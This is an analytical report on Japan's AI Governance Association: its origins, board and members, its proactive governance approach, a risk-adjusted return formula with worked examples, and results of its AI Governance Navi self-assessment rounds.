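# Japan's AI Governance Association (AIGA) and corporate AI governance practice

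## What AIGA is and what it means by AI governance

The AI Governance Association (AIガバナンス協会, or AIGA) is a general incorporated association of companies in Japan that work together on how to manage the risks of the AI they build, sell and use. It began in 2023, became a legal entity in October 2024 and had 126 full members in November 2025. AIGA sets voluntary goals for members, runs a self-assessment tool, comments on government policy and studies certification.

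Japanese ministries have mostly guided companies on AI through non-binding advice. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, traces this guidance from the communications ministry's draft guidelines on AI research in 2017, through the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019, to the economy ministry's governance guidelines of January 2022. The communications and economy ministries then issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, and version 1.2 appeared on 31 March 2026. KPMG's *いま企業に求められているAIガバナンスとは* (2024) explains that the Guidelines cover three business roles: a developer builds AI, a provider offers it in a product or service, and a user applies it in its own work. One company can hold more than one role. For example, a bank that buys a drafting tool for its staff is a user, and it also becomes a provider if it offers its customers a chatbot.

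Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. In a talk that July on AI and privacy governance, *AIガバナンスの現在地点とプライバシーガバナンスとの関係* (2025), AIGA's executive director, Hiroaki Sakuma, said the act gives the government an AI strategy headquarters, a basic plan, the task of issuing guidelines and the power to investigate risks. Technical guidance comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government body that opened in February 2024. According to JEITA's *AIに取り組む団体間の結束を強める交流イベントを開催* (2024), J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, told an industry gathering in October 2024 that the institute had published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). J-AISI has since also published guidance on company management, the *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026).

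Companies had AI principles well before AIGA existed. AIGA's members said they lacked a way to apply these principles in their daily work and a way to turn the experience of the most advanced firms into something other firms could copy.

### From a security firm's summit to an association

In March 2023 the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives held an event where organisations could compare how they governed AI. Its organisers argued that Japan should start from the problems its own companies and government perceive, rather than simply refer to earlier discussions in Europe and elsewhere.

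AIGA came out of the AI Risk Management Summit, held in Tokyo later that year by Robust Intelligence, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. Executives from 46 organisations attended, and one of the panels announced the new association. More than 25 companies had already joined, according to Robust Intelligence's *Reflecting on the AI Risk Management Summit 2023 in Tokyo* (2023), including the insurers Sompo and Manulife, the banking groups MUFG and Mizuho, the electronics makers NEC and Fujitsu, the staffing group Recruit, and Deloitte. AIGA's stated purpose was to bring different industries together to discuss AI governance and make proposals to policymakers, so that Japanese companies and society could use AI with confidence. Robust Intelligence took on the administration. Its account names no individual founders and is undated, though identifiers in the image files suggest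 it dates from mid-December.

The association was active well before it became a legal entity. In February 2024 it adopted its action goals, a statement of principles and measures that members should try to take. The same month it presented to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team, whose chairman, Masaaki Taira, had opened the Robust Intelligence summit. A study group met four times, twice on how companies organise AI governance and twice on the processes they follow. In August AIGA published a working paper based on those sessions.

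AIGA then incorporated in October 2024. It did so to expand both voluntary work by companies and its own outreach and policy proposals, according to *AIGAのご紹介と「AIガバナンスナビ」から見える企業実務の課題* (2024), a slide deck from that autumn. Speakers at the founding symposium on 25 October included the digital minister and people from Microsoft Japan, the telecoms company KDDI, the advertising group Hakuhodo DY and J-AISI.

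### Officers, members and working groups

AIGA has a general meeting, a board, an auditor and a secretariat. Its full members are companies, and its expert members are individuals. In late 2024 the association listed five expert members: a professor at Hitotsubashi University's innovation research institute and four practising lawyers.

Four working groups do AIGA's specialised work. The implementation group's discussions contributed to the AI Governance Navi, the self-assessment tool. A second group manages the action goals, a third prepares policy proposals, and the fourth works on certification and standards.

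The board below is the one that Sakuma (2025), in *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営・実務の現状と課題*, presented on 23 December 2025.

| Seat | Name | Position outside AIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Representative director | Kojin Oshiba | Co-founder of Robust Intelligence; director of AI engineering at Cisco |
| Representative director | Masashi Namatame | Senior managing executive officer, Tokio Marine Holdings (insurance) |
| Representative director | Hiroki Habuka | Chief executive of Smart Governance (advice on governance); lawyer; specially appointed professor, Kyoto University |
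| Director | Ayano Senaha | Director and chief operating officer, Recruit Holdings (staffing and online services) |
| Director | Tomohiko Katsuki | Director and managing executive officer, KDDI (telecoms) |
| Director | Tadashi Yamamoto | Managing executive officer, Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (banking) |
| Executive director | Hiroaki Sakuma | None listed; runs AIGA's secretariat |
| Executive director | Tomoharu Hase | Partner, Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu (audit) |
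| Auditor | Tomoko Tsuruno | Accountant; director of an environmental investment adviser |

The three representative directors still held their posts on 1 June 2026, when the AI Governance Association (2026) announced a joint research group on AI-generated content. Sakuma appears as executive director in *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026), the communications ministry's list of its AI governance panel's members as of 7 August 2026.

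AIGA grew from about 25 companies in 2023 to 67 full members by October 2024 and 126 by November 2025. Its members come from finance, insurance, telecoms, IT, global technology companies, human resources, manufacturing and infrastructure; healthcare was added later. AI News NQ Analysis' *MONO BRAIN Co., Ltd. Joins the AI Governance Association* (2026) reports one new full member in April 2026.

In December 2025 Sakuma called AIGA the only private consortium in Japan devoted to AI governance. On 21 July 2026 Habuka's company, Smart Governance, founded a Human-Centred AI Consortium with Hitachi, the web company GMO Pepabo and a Hakuhodo DY institute. IT Leaders' *AI任せで人間の思考は停止していないか？* (2026) lists research, practical deployment and policy proposals among the new consortium's activities, so the two groups overlap at least in part.

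### Governance as a way to use more AI

AIGA defines AI governance as the effort to get the most value from AI through appropriate risk management. Other Japanese definitions also emphasise value. *AI ガバナンスに関する基本的な考え方* (福田 and 小林, 2025), a paper for the Tokyo chapter of the IT auditors' association ISACA, cites the economy ministry's older definition of IT governance, in which a company organises itself to use IT strategically and get the greatest effect from it. The AI Guidelines for Business also pair risk control with benefit, but add that a company should keep risk at a level its stakeholders can accept. AIGA's shorter definition uses "appropriate" instead and doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate.

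AIGA's slogan for its approach is 攻めのAIガバナンス, literally AI governance "on the attack", or proactive AI governance. Sakuma argued for it in July 2025 on the grounds that Japanese companies tolerate little risk and need a template for governance. In Sakuma's view, without one, some companies will be too worried to use AI, solve their problems late and lose business, while others will use it without controls, have an accident and lose the public's trust. Governance is meant to prevent both. Sakuma cited a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY of executives at 500 companies, in which 95% said that they were investing in AI and 34% that they had finished building AI governance. The survey shows a gap between spending and control, but not that closing it would lead a cautious company to use more AI, as the argument for proactive governance assumes.

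Why should AI need governance of its own, when companies already have controls for software? Sakuma's December deck gives three technical reasons:

- The output is statistical, so some of it will be wrong, and it reflects any skew in the training data.
- Behaviour changes over time, through updates and further learning, so that a system can perform differently from one day to the next.
- It is hard to establish why a system produced a particular answer.

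Generative AI spreads these problems more widely. Earlier AI needed an engineer to operate it, but anyone who can type a sentence can use generative AI. One model can also serve many purposes its developer never considered.

AIGA sorts the resulting risks into safety and security. Safety risks are failures that nobody intended, such as false statements, unfair bias, harmful content and copyright infringement. By December 2025 Sakuma had added psychological dependence on AI and loss of skills through overuse to the July list.

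Security risks involve an attacker. Some attackers target the AI that a company has installed, for instance by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection), so that it malfunctions or reveals confidential information. Others use AI as a tool to write malware or spread disinformation. A third group of risks consists of wider social problems: lost jobs, inequality, electricity use, polarisation and loss of control over AI. A single company can do much less about these, and AIGA's practical advice deals mainly with the first two groups.

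### Two loops and two kinds of alignment

AIGA describes AI governance as two loops, based on a diagram in the AI Guidelines for Business. In the inner loop, the people running a project check each AI system's risks and effects and take countermeasures before putting it into use. In the outer loop, executives commit to governance, decide who is responsible, and evaluate and improve the rules and organisation that the projects rely on.

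Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer questions about claims. In the inner loop, the project team tests it for wrong answers and leaks of personal data, adds filters, and decides which questions should go to a human. In the outer loop, management decides who may approve such a launch, and changes the company's rules if three project teams run into the same gap in them. The company needs both loops, because a good policy protects nobody if no project follows it, and even a careful project team cannot decide by itself how much risk the company should carry. AI systems keep changing after launch, so the company has to check them before launch and repeatedly afterward.

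The loops describe who does what, but not whose aims the AI should serve. In July 2025, Sakuma addressed that question using a distinction from a 2023 paper by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit. "Alignment" here means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

**Direct alignment** is the fit between the system and the organisation operating it. The operator has to define its goal and express it technically, through the data it supplies and the measure the system optimises. Alignment can fail because no one knows a technical method for building in a value such as privacy, because it is unclear how work and responsibility are divided between staff and the system, or because the system is too opaque for anyone to verify that it meets the requirements.

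**Social alignment** is the fit between the operator's aims and the values of everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. Operators pursue it mostly through communication: impact assessments, contracts with suppliers, disclosure and consultation. It fails when the company's AI policy doesn't reflect legal and ethical concerns, or when the people affected have no way to take part in the process.

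Two cases from the same talk fit the distinction well, although Sakuma presented them only as safety risks. New York City offered small businesses a chatbot for advice on regulations. The chatbot told them that they could legally fire a worker who complained of sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese that rats had gnawed. This was a failure of direct alignment, because the system did not give the correct advice the city wanted. The city was criticized despite the disclaimers on the page.

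IBM Japan had the other kind of difficulty. In 2019 it announced that it would use AI in setting pay, with 40 factors feeding the assessment. The AI may have done just what management wanted, but the labour union objected on grounds of privacy, discrimination, opacity and managers' tendency to defer to a machine, and took the dispute to Tokyo's labour relations commission. The two sides settled in August 2024. IBM Japan agreed to disclose every factor, explain how each relates to the pay rules, reveal the relevant AI suggestions when a decision goes against an employee, and consult the union over later doubts. Model testing would not have produced those terms. The union won them because it had the standing to insist on them, and many people affected by AI have no such body to represent them.

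### Whose forum

AIGA describes itself as a forum for all kinds of stakeholders in AI. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), which works with AIGA to promote its own AI risk certificate in Japan, calls AIGA "industry-led". The board's membership supports that description, since every director except Sakuma holds a post at a company.

Several officers and members also come from firms that earn money when other companies take AI governance seriously. Oshiba co-founded the security company that first administered AIGA, and which was recommending automated testing and an "AI Firewall" at the summit where the association was announced. Habuka's firm advises organisations on governance. Hase is a partner in an audit firm, and auditors are well placed to sell outside assurance of AI controls. Sakuma, who heads the secretariat, worked at Robust Intelligence before AIGA and in July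 2025 was also helping Smart Governance's clients build their governance of technology. Those are the companies of two of AIGA's three representative directors. MONO BRAIN, which joined in April 2026, sells an AI security platform.

These people work in the field, and without them AIGA would know less about attacks and audits. But when AIGA recommends technical defences or third-party checks, some of the people who run it stand to gain because they sell these services. The insurer, the bank, the telecoms company and the staffing group on the board are large users of AI, so they benefit instead from standards they can meet and rules that stay flexible. That may limit the sellers' influence, but it does little for employees, customers or the public.

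The communications ministry's AI governance panel, on which Sakuma sits, includes people from Fujitsu, SoftBank, Google and Amazon Web Services. It also includes a director of Shufuren, the housewives' federation that campaigns for consumers, and the head of a group concerned with technology for older people. AIGA's board has no seats for such groups. AIGA does bring in outsiders on the safety of AI-generated content through its June 2026 joint research group with the Trust & Safety Association, chaired by an academic from Kyushu University. By Sakuma's account of social alignment, the people an AI system affects need a way to influence decisions about it, but at AIGA they depend largely on companies to raise their concerns.

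## Deciding where to use AI and whether the return justifies the risk

AIGA's advice to executives on choosing AI projects is in *Management Decision-Making and Governance in the AI Era*, a strategy report published as version 1.0 in November 2025. AIGA does not appear to have released a later version as of December 2026. Members and outside experts contributed, including the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai. The report's English subtitle uses the phrase "aggressive" AI governance, another translation of the slogan for proactive AI governance.

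In the December 2025 deck, Sakuma bases the report on the argument for proactive governance, which is that a company can avoid AI risk by not using AI but may then fall behind its competitors. The financial regulator made a similar argument in March 2025, when it warned banks and insurers of the "risk of not taking on challenges", according to *AI利活用における法的リスク管理とガバナンス態勢の構築* (Fukuoka and Yamamoto, 2025). The regulator also listed uncertain return on investment among the obstacles to adoption, and AIGA's method is meant to reduce that uncertainty.

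### Do Japanese companies use too little AI?

AIGA holds that Japanese companies lag behind foreign ones and lose heavily as a result. Sakuma cited a communications ministry survey in which 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI for at least one task, compared with 90.6% in the United States and 95.8% in China. Only 23.7% of the Japanese companies had a policy of using it actively. The ministry repeated the survey in early 2026 and published the results that July in its annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026).

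| Companies using generative AI for at least one task | Fiscal 2024 survey | Fiscal 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 55.2% | 86.4% |
| United States | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Germany | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| China | 95.8% | 98.1% |

In one year Japan's gap with the United States shrank from 35 percentage points to less than 5. MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) reported the new Japanese figure, 86.4%, as the share of Japanese companies, but the sample is narrower. According to the white paper's appendix, the 515 Japanese respondents came from a survey company's online panel. All were managers at firms with at least ten employees that had already begun to digitalise, and 353 worked at large firms. The figure also leaves out respondents who didn't know their company's policy on generative AI. The share among all Japanese companies is probably lower.

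AIGA's case is stronger on how deeply companies use AI. In the white paper, 27.0% of Japanese respondents said their company made no organised effort to change its work with generative AI, compared with less than 5% in each of the other countries. The ministry asked about 14 kinds of work, and no more than 12% of Japanese companies had rebuilt the process around AI in any of them. *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* (入谷, 2026) analyses a separate survey of more than 1,100 companies, of which only 36% were using AI at the level of the business.

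None of these figures measures lost profit. AIGA also cites McKinsey's 2023 estimate that AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, but a global figure is little help in estimating what a particular Japanese company loses by not using AI.

The white paper gives mixed support to AIGA's view that fear of risk explains the lag. Japanese managers were more likely than American ones to worry about leaks of company information (46.4% against 36.9%) and less likely to see no risk at all (2.9% against 12.0%), but they were also less likely to worry about inaccurate output, bias and privacy. *データ活用の基盤となるデータ・AIガバナンスについて*, which Sakuma presented to a government panel in November 2025, offers some evidence that weak governance holds companies back. It cites a survey by the data software company Precisely, in which 62% of 565 organisations named poor data governance as an obstacle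 to using AI. Most of the organisations surveyed were in the United States, however, and data governance is only part of AI governance.

AIGA also criticises the Japanese habit of starting small. It argues that a successful trial won't spread through a company whose management has set no goals, so executives should lead from the top. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the Japan Deep Learning Association, gives almost the opposite advice in a sponsored interview, Nikkei Business' *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート* (2026). He tells companies simply to use AI, beginning with easy jobs such as drafting documents, and to build enthusiasm from small successes. He also calls the use of AI "offence" and governance "defence", whereas AIGA's slogan treats governance itself as offence. A company can combine small trials with leadership from the top if management decides in advance what a trial must achieve to be extended.

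### Five steps to a decision

AIGA asks executives to learn the basics of AI and to treat its adoption as a large change in how the company works that should lead to better and faster decisions. Its framework has five steps, numbered 0 to 4.

Management first describes what the company should become in an age of AI, in line with its existing mission, so that later choices can be judged against that aim. The drug maker Chugai, one of the white paper's cases, wants AI to create new value in research as well as make it more efficient, so a tool that only speeds up paperwork would meet half of the aim. The step fails if the aim is too vague to rule anything out, as with "become an AI-driven company," which fits any project a vendor might propose.

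Next, AIGA wants companies to take an inventory of the AI they already use, to prevent "invisible risks". Matsuo gives the example of an AI tool that staff use without the organisation's knowledge and that is connected to internal systems. An inventory can easily miss such tools, especially if no one is in charge of it. Mitoma, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that companies less advanced in AI often have no department overseeing it. Planning, legal, compliance and digital teams each deal only with the part that touches their own work. These teams might never learn of a tool that marketing staff bought on a monthly subscription.

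With an aim and an inventory, the company should draw up a broad list of AI uses that could close the gap between them. For example, the air-conditioner maker Daikin expects to have fewer experienced engineers in future, so it built an AI agent that watches video of repair work and alerts the engineer to missed checks. Companies that search less widely tend to settle on whatever is easiest. About 70% of Japanese respondents to the ministry's survey used generative AI for minutes and emails, and 72.3% felt a benefit from doing so. For every other kind of work, the share who felt a benefit was below 43%.

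The company then weighs each candidate use's benefits against its risks, in words as well as numbers, and includes the cost of controls. It should then decide whether to proceed, change the plan or stop. The danger is that a project's sponsor estimates both the benefits and the risks, and overstates the benefits. AIGA offers a formula for the numerical part.

Finally, the company revisits the decision as technology and society change. AIGA includes the original aim in this review, as well as the estimates of benefit and risk. A better model may make an abandoned project worthwhile, and a new kind of attack may mean a current project no longer is. The review fails if nobody has set a date or budget for it. In the white paper, 29.1% of Japanese respondents reported regular evaluation after launch, compared with 45.7% in the United States.

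### Return on capital after expected losses

AIGA's formula adapts return on invested capital, a standard measure that divides a business's operating profit after tax (NOPAT) by the capital put into it. AIGA subtracts expected losses from the profit and adds the cost of controls to the capital:

AI-RA-ROIC = (NOPAT − RAAC) / (invested capital + cost of added controls)

The risk-adjusted AI cost (RAAC) is the frequency of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, an event that would cost ¥200 million and has a one-in-five chance of happening each year has a RAAC of ¥40 million.

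The insurer's claims chatbot is again the example, with invented figures in millions of yen. The chatbot earns 120 a year after tax on invested capital of 1,000. Each year it has a 0.2 chance of giving seriously wrong advice, which would cost 200. The insurer could pay staff 50 a year to check the riskier answers, which would cut the chance to 0.05.

| Option | NOPAT | Expected loss | Capital plus controls | Return |
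|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 120 | 40 | 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Control treated as capital | 120 | 10 | 1,050 | 10.5% |
| Control treated as an expense | 85 | 10 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

Under the simple formula, the control raises the return from 8.0% to 10.5%. But checking answers is a running cost and belongs with the year's expenses. At a tax rate of 30%, an expense of 50 lowers profit after tax by 35. This reduces the return to 7.5%, and on this measure the insurer should go without the control.

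The reason is that the insurer would spend 50 a year to avoid an average loss of 30. Treating the 50 as capital hides this, because only a small fraction of it then counts against each year's return. Under the simple formula, the insurer could pay up to 375 a year for the same control before the return fell back to 8.0%. If the cost is treated as an expense, the limit is about 43.

AIGA warns in a note that its simple formula may put the return "somewhat" too high, and that a strict calculation would divide the costs of controls between expenses and capital according to their accounting treatment. In this example, the formula overstates the return by three percentage points, which reverses the decision. The error is much smaller for a one-off purchase. If the insurer bought testing equipment for 50 and wrote it off over five years, the first year's return would be about 9.8%, compared with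 the formula's 10.5%. However, AI systems keep changing after launch, so much of the cost of controlling them recurs every year.

The insurer also needs to compare the percentage return with its cost of capital. A project returning 7.5% is worth doing if that cost is 5%, but not if it is 9%.

### What expected loss leaves out

Even with correct accounting, the result depends on how often losses occur, which the company may have little means of knowing. If the chance of a serious error without the control were 0.225 instead of 0.2, the insurer would do equally well with or without the control, and any higher chance would favour using it. An insurer with a new chatbot has no record to show whether serious errors happen once in five years or slightly more often. A change to the underlying model could also make last year's record a poor guide. Sakuma's deck shows recorded AI incidents rising,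 but calculating their frequency also requires a count of the systems in use. A range of estimates is safer than a single one, and if the decision changes within that range, the company should run a limited trial before relying on the formula.

Averages also hide rare disasters. A 0.2 chance of losing 200 and a 0.002 chance of losing 20,000 both have an expected loss of 40, so they produce the same AI-RA-ROIC. An insurer could absorb a loss of 200 from other income, but a loss of 20,000 is twenty times the capital in the project and might bankrupt the company. The formula has no term for the worst loss management will risk, so management has to set that limit separately. The judgement in words that AIGA requests could include it.

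The strategy report distinguishes business risks, which harm the company, from social risks, which harm people outside it. The formula counts harm to outsiders only when it costs the company money, for example through compensation or lost customers. A case from Sakuma's November talk shows how much harm this can leave out. Dutch authorities used AI to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused more than 20,000 households. Dual nationality appears to have been an important risk indicator. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which is less than €140 per household, and the victims were also owed compensation. If officials had expected neither a fine nor compensation, their estimate of the loss would have been close to zero, although the families would have suffered just as much.

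How much of such harm a Japanese company has to bear depends on the law. The AI Promotion Act contains no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles is in effect addressed to companies (One Asia Lawyers, 2026, *日本のAI法制*). Mitoma and colleagues list copyright claims, damage to reputation and liability for wrongful harm as the main exposures. In April 2026 the economy ministry published guidance on how existing civil liability law applies to AI (summarised in Shirane and Yasuda, 2026). Its hypothetical cases include a clothing company that unknowingly uses a generated image that closely resembles someone else's, and a contractor that relies on AI to inspect goods. These cases help a company judge when it might have to pay damages, but they don't help with harms that victims never discover or cannot afford to sue over. For those harms, a company needs a rule that applies whatever the return.

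### Disclosure and the duties of directors

AIGA wants companies, investors and government to agree on how a company should disclose its use and governance of AI. PwC Japan counted the companies that mention AI governance or related terms in their annual securities reports. The number barely changed from 2022 to 2023 and has risen since 2024. Investors learn very little from a mention about what a company does, so AIGA also wants objective criteria for judging governance. If companies start to publish risk-adjusted returns, they will also have to publish the loss estimates and accounting choices. Otherwise the insurer in the example could report either 10.5% or 7.5% for the same project.

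AIGA also proposes a public framework for assessing new opportunities and risks, and offers itself as one venue for it. If companies pooled their incident records there, they could estimate how often losses occur more accurately than any of them could alone.

The remaining proposal is to make the use and governance of AI an essential responsibility of the board. Sakuma's deck supports this by quoting a June 2025 report on the legal risks of AI at financial institutions, written by a study group at the Bank of Japan's research institute. In the group's view, an organisation that decides to use AI must also manage the risks, and directors' existing duty to set up internal controls includes AI governance. The group considers directors ultimately responsible within the organisation for its use of AI. This is an expert legal interpretation, not a court ruling, but it gives directors a reason to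 act before a court decides the question. J-AISI's 2026 manual adds that companies of every size increasingly need someone to do the work of a chief AI officer. The board can delegate that work, but in the study group's view it keeps the final responsibility.

The study group's view supports only half of AIGA's proposal. The passage Sakuma quotes requires organisations that have decided to use AI to govern it, but it does not say that directors must use AI in the first place. AIGA bases that claim on its economic argument about missed opportunities. A board that has weighed a project carefully and turned it down could still have done its duty.

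## Checking a company's controls with the AI Governance Navi

Once a company decides to use AI, its management needs to know whether the necessary controls exist. AIGA members can check this with the AI Governance Navi (AIガバナンスナビ), a self-assessment in which they score the maturity of their AI governance. The Navi developed from the action goals that AIGA adopted in February 2024.

### From action goals to a list of tasks

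In one part of the action goals, AIGA commits itself to practices such as building a common understanding across industries and concentrating effort where the risk is greatest. The other part is an action plan for members that covers six kinds of risk: personal data and privacy, intellectual property, safety and performance, fairness, malicious actors, and the supply chain. The plan also includes continuous risk management, an objective viewpoint, explanations to outsiders, and education.

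By the time of Sakuma's December 2025 deck, AIGA had added two more goals: designing AI so that people can interact with it safely, and working better with highly autonomous AI such as agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Most of the original goals concern the data a system takes in or the answers it gives. The new ones address problems that can arise even when each answer is acceptable. For example, a chatbot might be accurate and fair but leave a lonely customer dependent on it, and an agent that approves small insurance claims could pay a thousand of them before a person reviews any.

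A goal such as "fairness" doesn't specify what a compliance officer should do next, and AIGA's members wanted a way to turn principles into practice. AIGA started with its study group, where companies presented their own cases to one another. It then selected practices that could serve as models, published them in the August 2024 working paper, and combined them with the action goals to make the Navi's list of tasks.

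Basing the tasks on leading companies' practices makes them realistic, because some company has usually tried something similar. It could also leave gaps where even those companies had done little. AIGA partly guards against such gaps by matching the list to regulations and guidelines in Japan and abroad.

Another reason Sakuma gave for the tool, in the December deck, is that companies face many guidance documents that differ in author, legal force, purpose, scope and detail. The Navi is meant to bring these together and show how each task corresponds to documents such as the AI Guidelines for Business. AIGA keeps the broad outline fixed and revises the contents as technology and rules change. The Guidelines changed again in March 2026, so a company using an older version of the Navi should check that version's references against the current Guidelines.

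### Thirty-six items in five areas

Members used version 1.1 of the Navi in September 2025. As of December 2026, this appears to be the latest version and the latest round that AIGA has made public.

| Area | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and processes | 6 | An AI policy; rules for using AI; a response to high-risk AI |
| Awareness and training | 5 | A record of where the company uses AI; training for people who manage AI risk |
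| Organisation | 5 | A clear owner among the executives; an objective viewpoint inside the company; an incident procedure |
| Specific risks | 10 | Proper use of personal data; measures against wrong output; technical defences against attack |
| Transparency and accountability | 10 | Continuous risk management; technical checks by a third party; traceable data |

The items are more specific than the action goals. For example, the goal on malicious actors corresponds to three items: technical measures against misuse of AI, technical measures against attacks on AI, and rules to prevent both. Separate items show when a company does well on rules but lacks technical measures. It might, for instance, forbid staff to feed documents from unknown senders into a chatbot but have no filter to catch a hidden instruction when somebody forgets.

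The Navi also divides the goal of an objective viewpoint into several items. One concerns independent judgement inside the company, another an outside view of its organisation and rules, and another technical testing by a third party. An internal audit team would help with only the first.

The list covers the newer goals less well. One item covers how people interact with AI, but it also covers diversity and inclusion. No item's title mentions agents, so a company that uses them has to consider them under broader headings, such as high-risk AI and continuous risk management. It could complete the whole assessment without asking what an agent is allowed to do unsupervised.

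AIGA distinguishes items that need a company-wide response from items whose content depends on how the company uses AI. The second kind is hard to score when a company has several AI systems. For example, an insurer might check its claims chatbot carefully for wrong answers but never check the tool that summarises its meetings. It could reasonably give itself a high score because the riskier system is under control, or a middling one because half its systems are unchecked. Management would learn more from separate scores for the riskiest systems than from a single figure.

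Sakuma's presentations report average scores without defining the levels behind them. Their charts divide items into those averaging at least 2.5 and those averaging less. A score of 2.5 is the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 5 or from 1 to 4, but is below the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. AIGA's autumn 2024 deck cited the government's DX Promotion Indicators, a self-assessment for digital transformation, as an example of how companies might use the Navi, but did not say that the two share a scale. The averages therefore show which areas are ahead of others, but not whether a company at 2.5 has adequate controls.

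### Incident response, from question to remedy

Item 10 covers whether a company has a procedure for responding to incidents. In September 2025, many companies were still working out whether AI needed its own procedure, according to Sakuma's December deck.

Suppose the insurer has a procedure for system failures and data leaks that starts when the IT department raises an alarm or someone reports missing data. Then an update to the underlying model causes the claims chatbot to wrongly tell customers that their policies cover flood damage. The system is running normally and no data has leaked, so the procedure never starts. Call centre staff hear the complaints but don't know whom to tell. The IT department might not recognise the advice as wrong even if it saw it.

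To score itself on this item, the insurer should check that it has an incident manual, and also ask who may switch the chatbot off, whether anyone can find the customers who received the wrong answer, whether the vendor has to help, and whether anyone has rehearsed the steps. A sensible scale would place an insurer with no answers near the bottom and one with written and rehearsed answers near the top, though the Navi's own levels may divide the range differently.

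The insurer may need only modest changes. It could add wrong advice to the events that trigger its existing procedure, give the head of claims the power to suspend the chatbot, keep records of conversations, and write the vendor's duties into the contract. Some of these changes would also help with other items, such as traceable data and governance across the supply chain. A separate AI procedure might make matters worse, because if the chatbot leaked personal data, staff would have to decide which of two manuals applied before they could act.

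The same example shows why scores from different companies are hard to compare. Two insurers might have identical manuals, but one may give itself a high score because it has concluded that its general procedure covers AI, while the other thinks harder about the flood example and gives itself a low score.

### Three rounds and no trend

AIGA has reported three rounds of results.

| Round | Version of the Navi | Companies | Mean score |
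|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Trial | 15 | 2.70 |
| April 2025 | 1.0 | 35 | 2.51 |
| September 2025 | 1.1 | 37 | 2.50 |

The companies in every round came from a similar range of industries, including IT, telecoms, insurance, banking, securities, infrastructure and manufacturing. The trial covered particular uses of generative AI, such as drafting internal documents, answering employees' questions from company files and running chatbots for customers, whereas the later rounds assessed the governance of each company as an organisation. AIGA also revised the tool between April and September 2025, as the two version numbers in Sakuma's November 2025 presentation confirm.

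The fall from 2.70 to 2.51 therefore doesn't mean that governance got worse. If all 15 companies in the trial had taken part again and improved, raising their average to 2.90, the overall mean would still have dropped to 2.51 if the 20 newcomers averaged about 2.22. Similarly, the near-identical means in April and September don't show that nothing changed, because new companies joined in September and the questions were different.

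The companies also chose to take part. The 37 participants in September equal 29% of the 126 full members AIGA had two months later, and those members had already joined an association devoted to AI governance. A company with a governance team has the staff to fill in 36 items, so the respondents are probably ahead of other Japanese companies. But some weaker companies may have taken part to learn from the others. After the trial, AIGA shared details of each company's practices only among those that had completed the assessment.

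AIGA's presentations describe the results as self-assessments and mention no outside check. AIGA publishes no individual company's score, which removes one reason to exaggerate, but the person filling in the form may have built the controls and may overrate them. Scores can also be too low. A team that has just learned how prompt injection works might lower its score for technical defences without having removed any. To measure progress, AIGA would need the same companies to answer the same questions more than once, and an outsider to check at least some of the answers.

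### Companies that build AI and companies that buy it

In a July 2025 talk, Sakuma broke down the April round's results by role. Developers averaged 2.71, providers 2.58 and users 2.44.

These groups overlap heavily, with 19 developers, 25 providers and 31 users among only 35 companies. Just 16 of the companies were not developers, so at least 15 of the 31 users were also developers, and their scores count in both averages. The published figures therefore make the difference between developers and other companies look smaller than it was.

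If the overall mean of 2.51 is a simple average, the 35 companies scored about 87.9 points in total. The 19 developers scored about 51.5 of those points, so the other 16 companies averaged about 2.3. The gap between companies that build AI and those that don't would then be about 0.4, compared with 0.27 between the published averages for developers and users.

Sakuma also reported an average score of 2.2 for companies that only use AI and 2.1 for those that both provide and use it. The presentation doesn't give the size of either group, and one or two companies could easily account for the 0.1 difference. The April results differ more clearly between companies that build AI and companies that don't.

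Builders made up more than half of the respondents in April and apparently did again in September, when AIGA counted each company once and classed any that built AI as developers. Most Japanese companies buy their AI, so this mix probably raises the mean. If builders had been a fifth of the April sample and each group had kept its average, the overall mean would have been about 2.4.

The companies that didn't build AI were especially weak on measures against specific risks. AIGA infers from the scores that this is because companies buying AI as an online service leave safety to the vendor and can do only a limited amount themselves. One anonymous answer is consistent with this explanation. The company had chosen models and services with built-in filters for harmful inputs and outputs, and had not installed a firewall or filter from another supplier.

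Such a company can score low and still have safe AI, because its vendor may well run better defences than a regional insurer could build. But the vendor doesn't know which answers would mislead that insurer's customers, and it may change the model without asking. The insurer needs to find out what the vendor tests, get a contract that requires notice of model changes, and run its own tests on the questions its customers ask. This work falls under the Navi's item on governance across the whole value chain. AIGA found that users had difficulty there too, which suggests that many of them depend on vendors without a good way to check on them.

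### Rules are ahead of defences

Scores have followed a broadly similar pattern across areas in all three rounds. In the trial, organisation averaged above 3 and transparency was somewhat behind the other areas. In April 2025, written rules and organisation both averaged above 2.8, while transparency and accountability scored low. AIGA said the September distribution was much the same. This pattern is firmer evidence than the overall means because it compares areas within each group of companies, although companies might still rate a written policy more generously than a technical defence.

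By September most companies had named people responsible for AI, and training on the rules was widespread, but many had yet to define the skills AI governance requires. One company said it offered training but had not set out what people needed to know for the different ways they worked with AI. Another had gone further and involved its personnel department in plans to recruit and develop staff.

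Companies were better at writing rules than at revising them. One anonymous company's governance department did collect news of incidents and regulations and use it to update the company's definitions of risk. A company that answered in the April round had a more common difficulty. It required a plan for anything it judged high-risk, whether or not AI was involved, but had not decided what to do about high-risk AI in particular.

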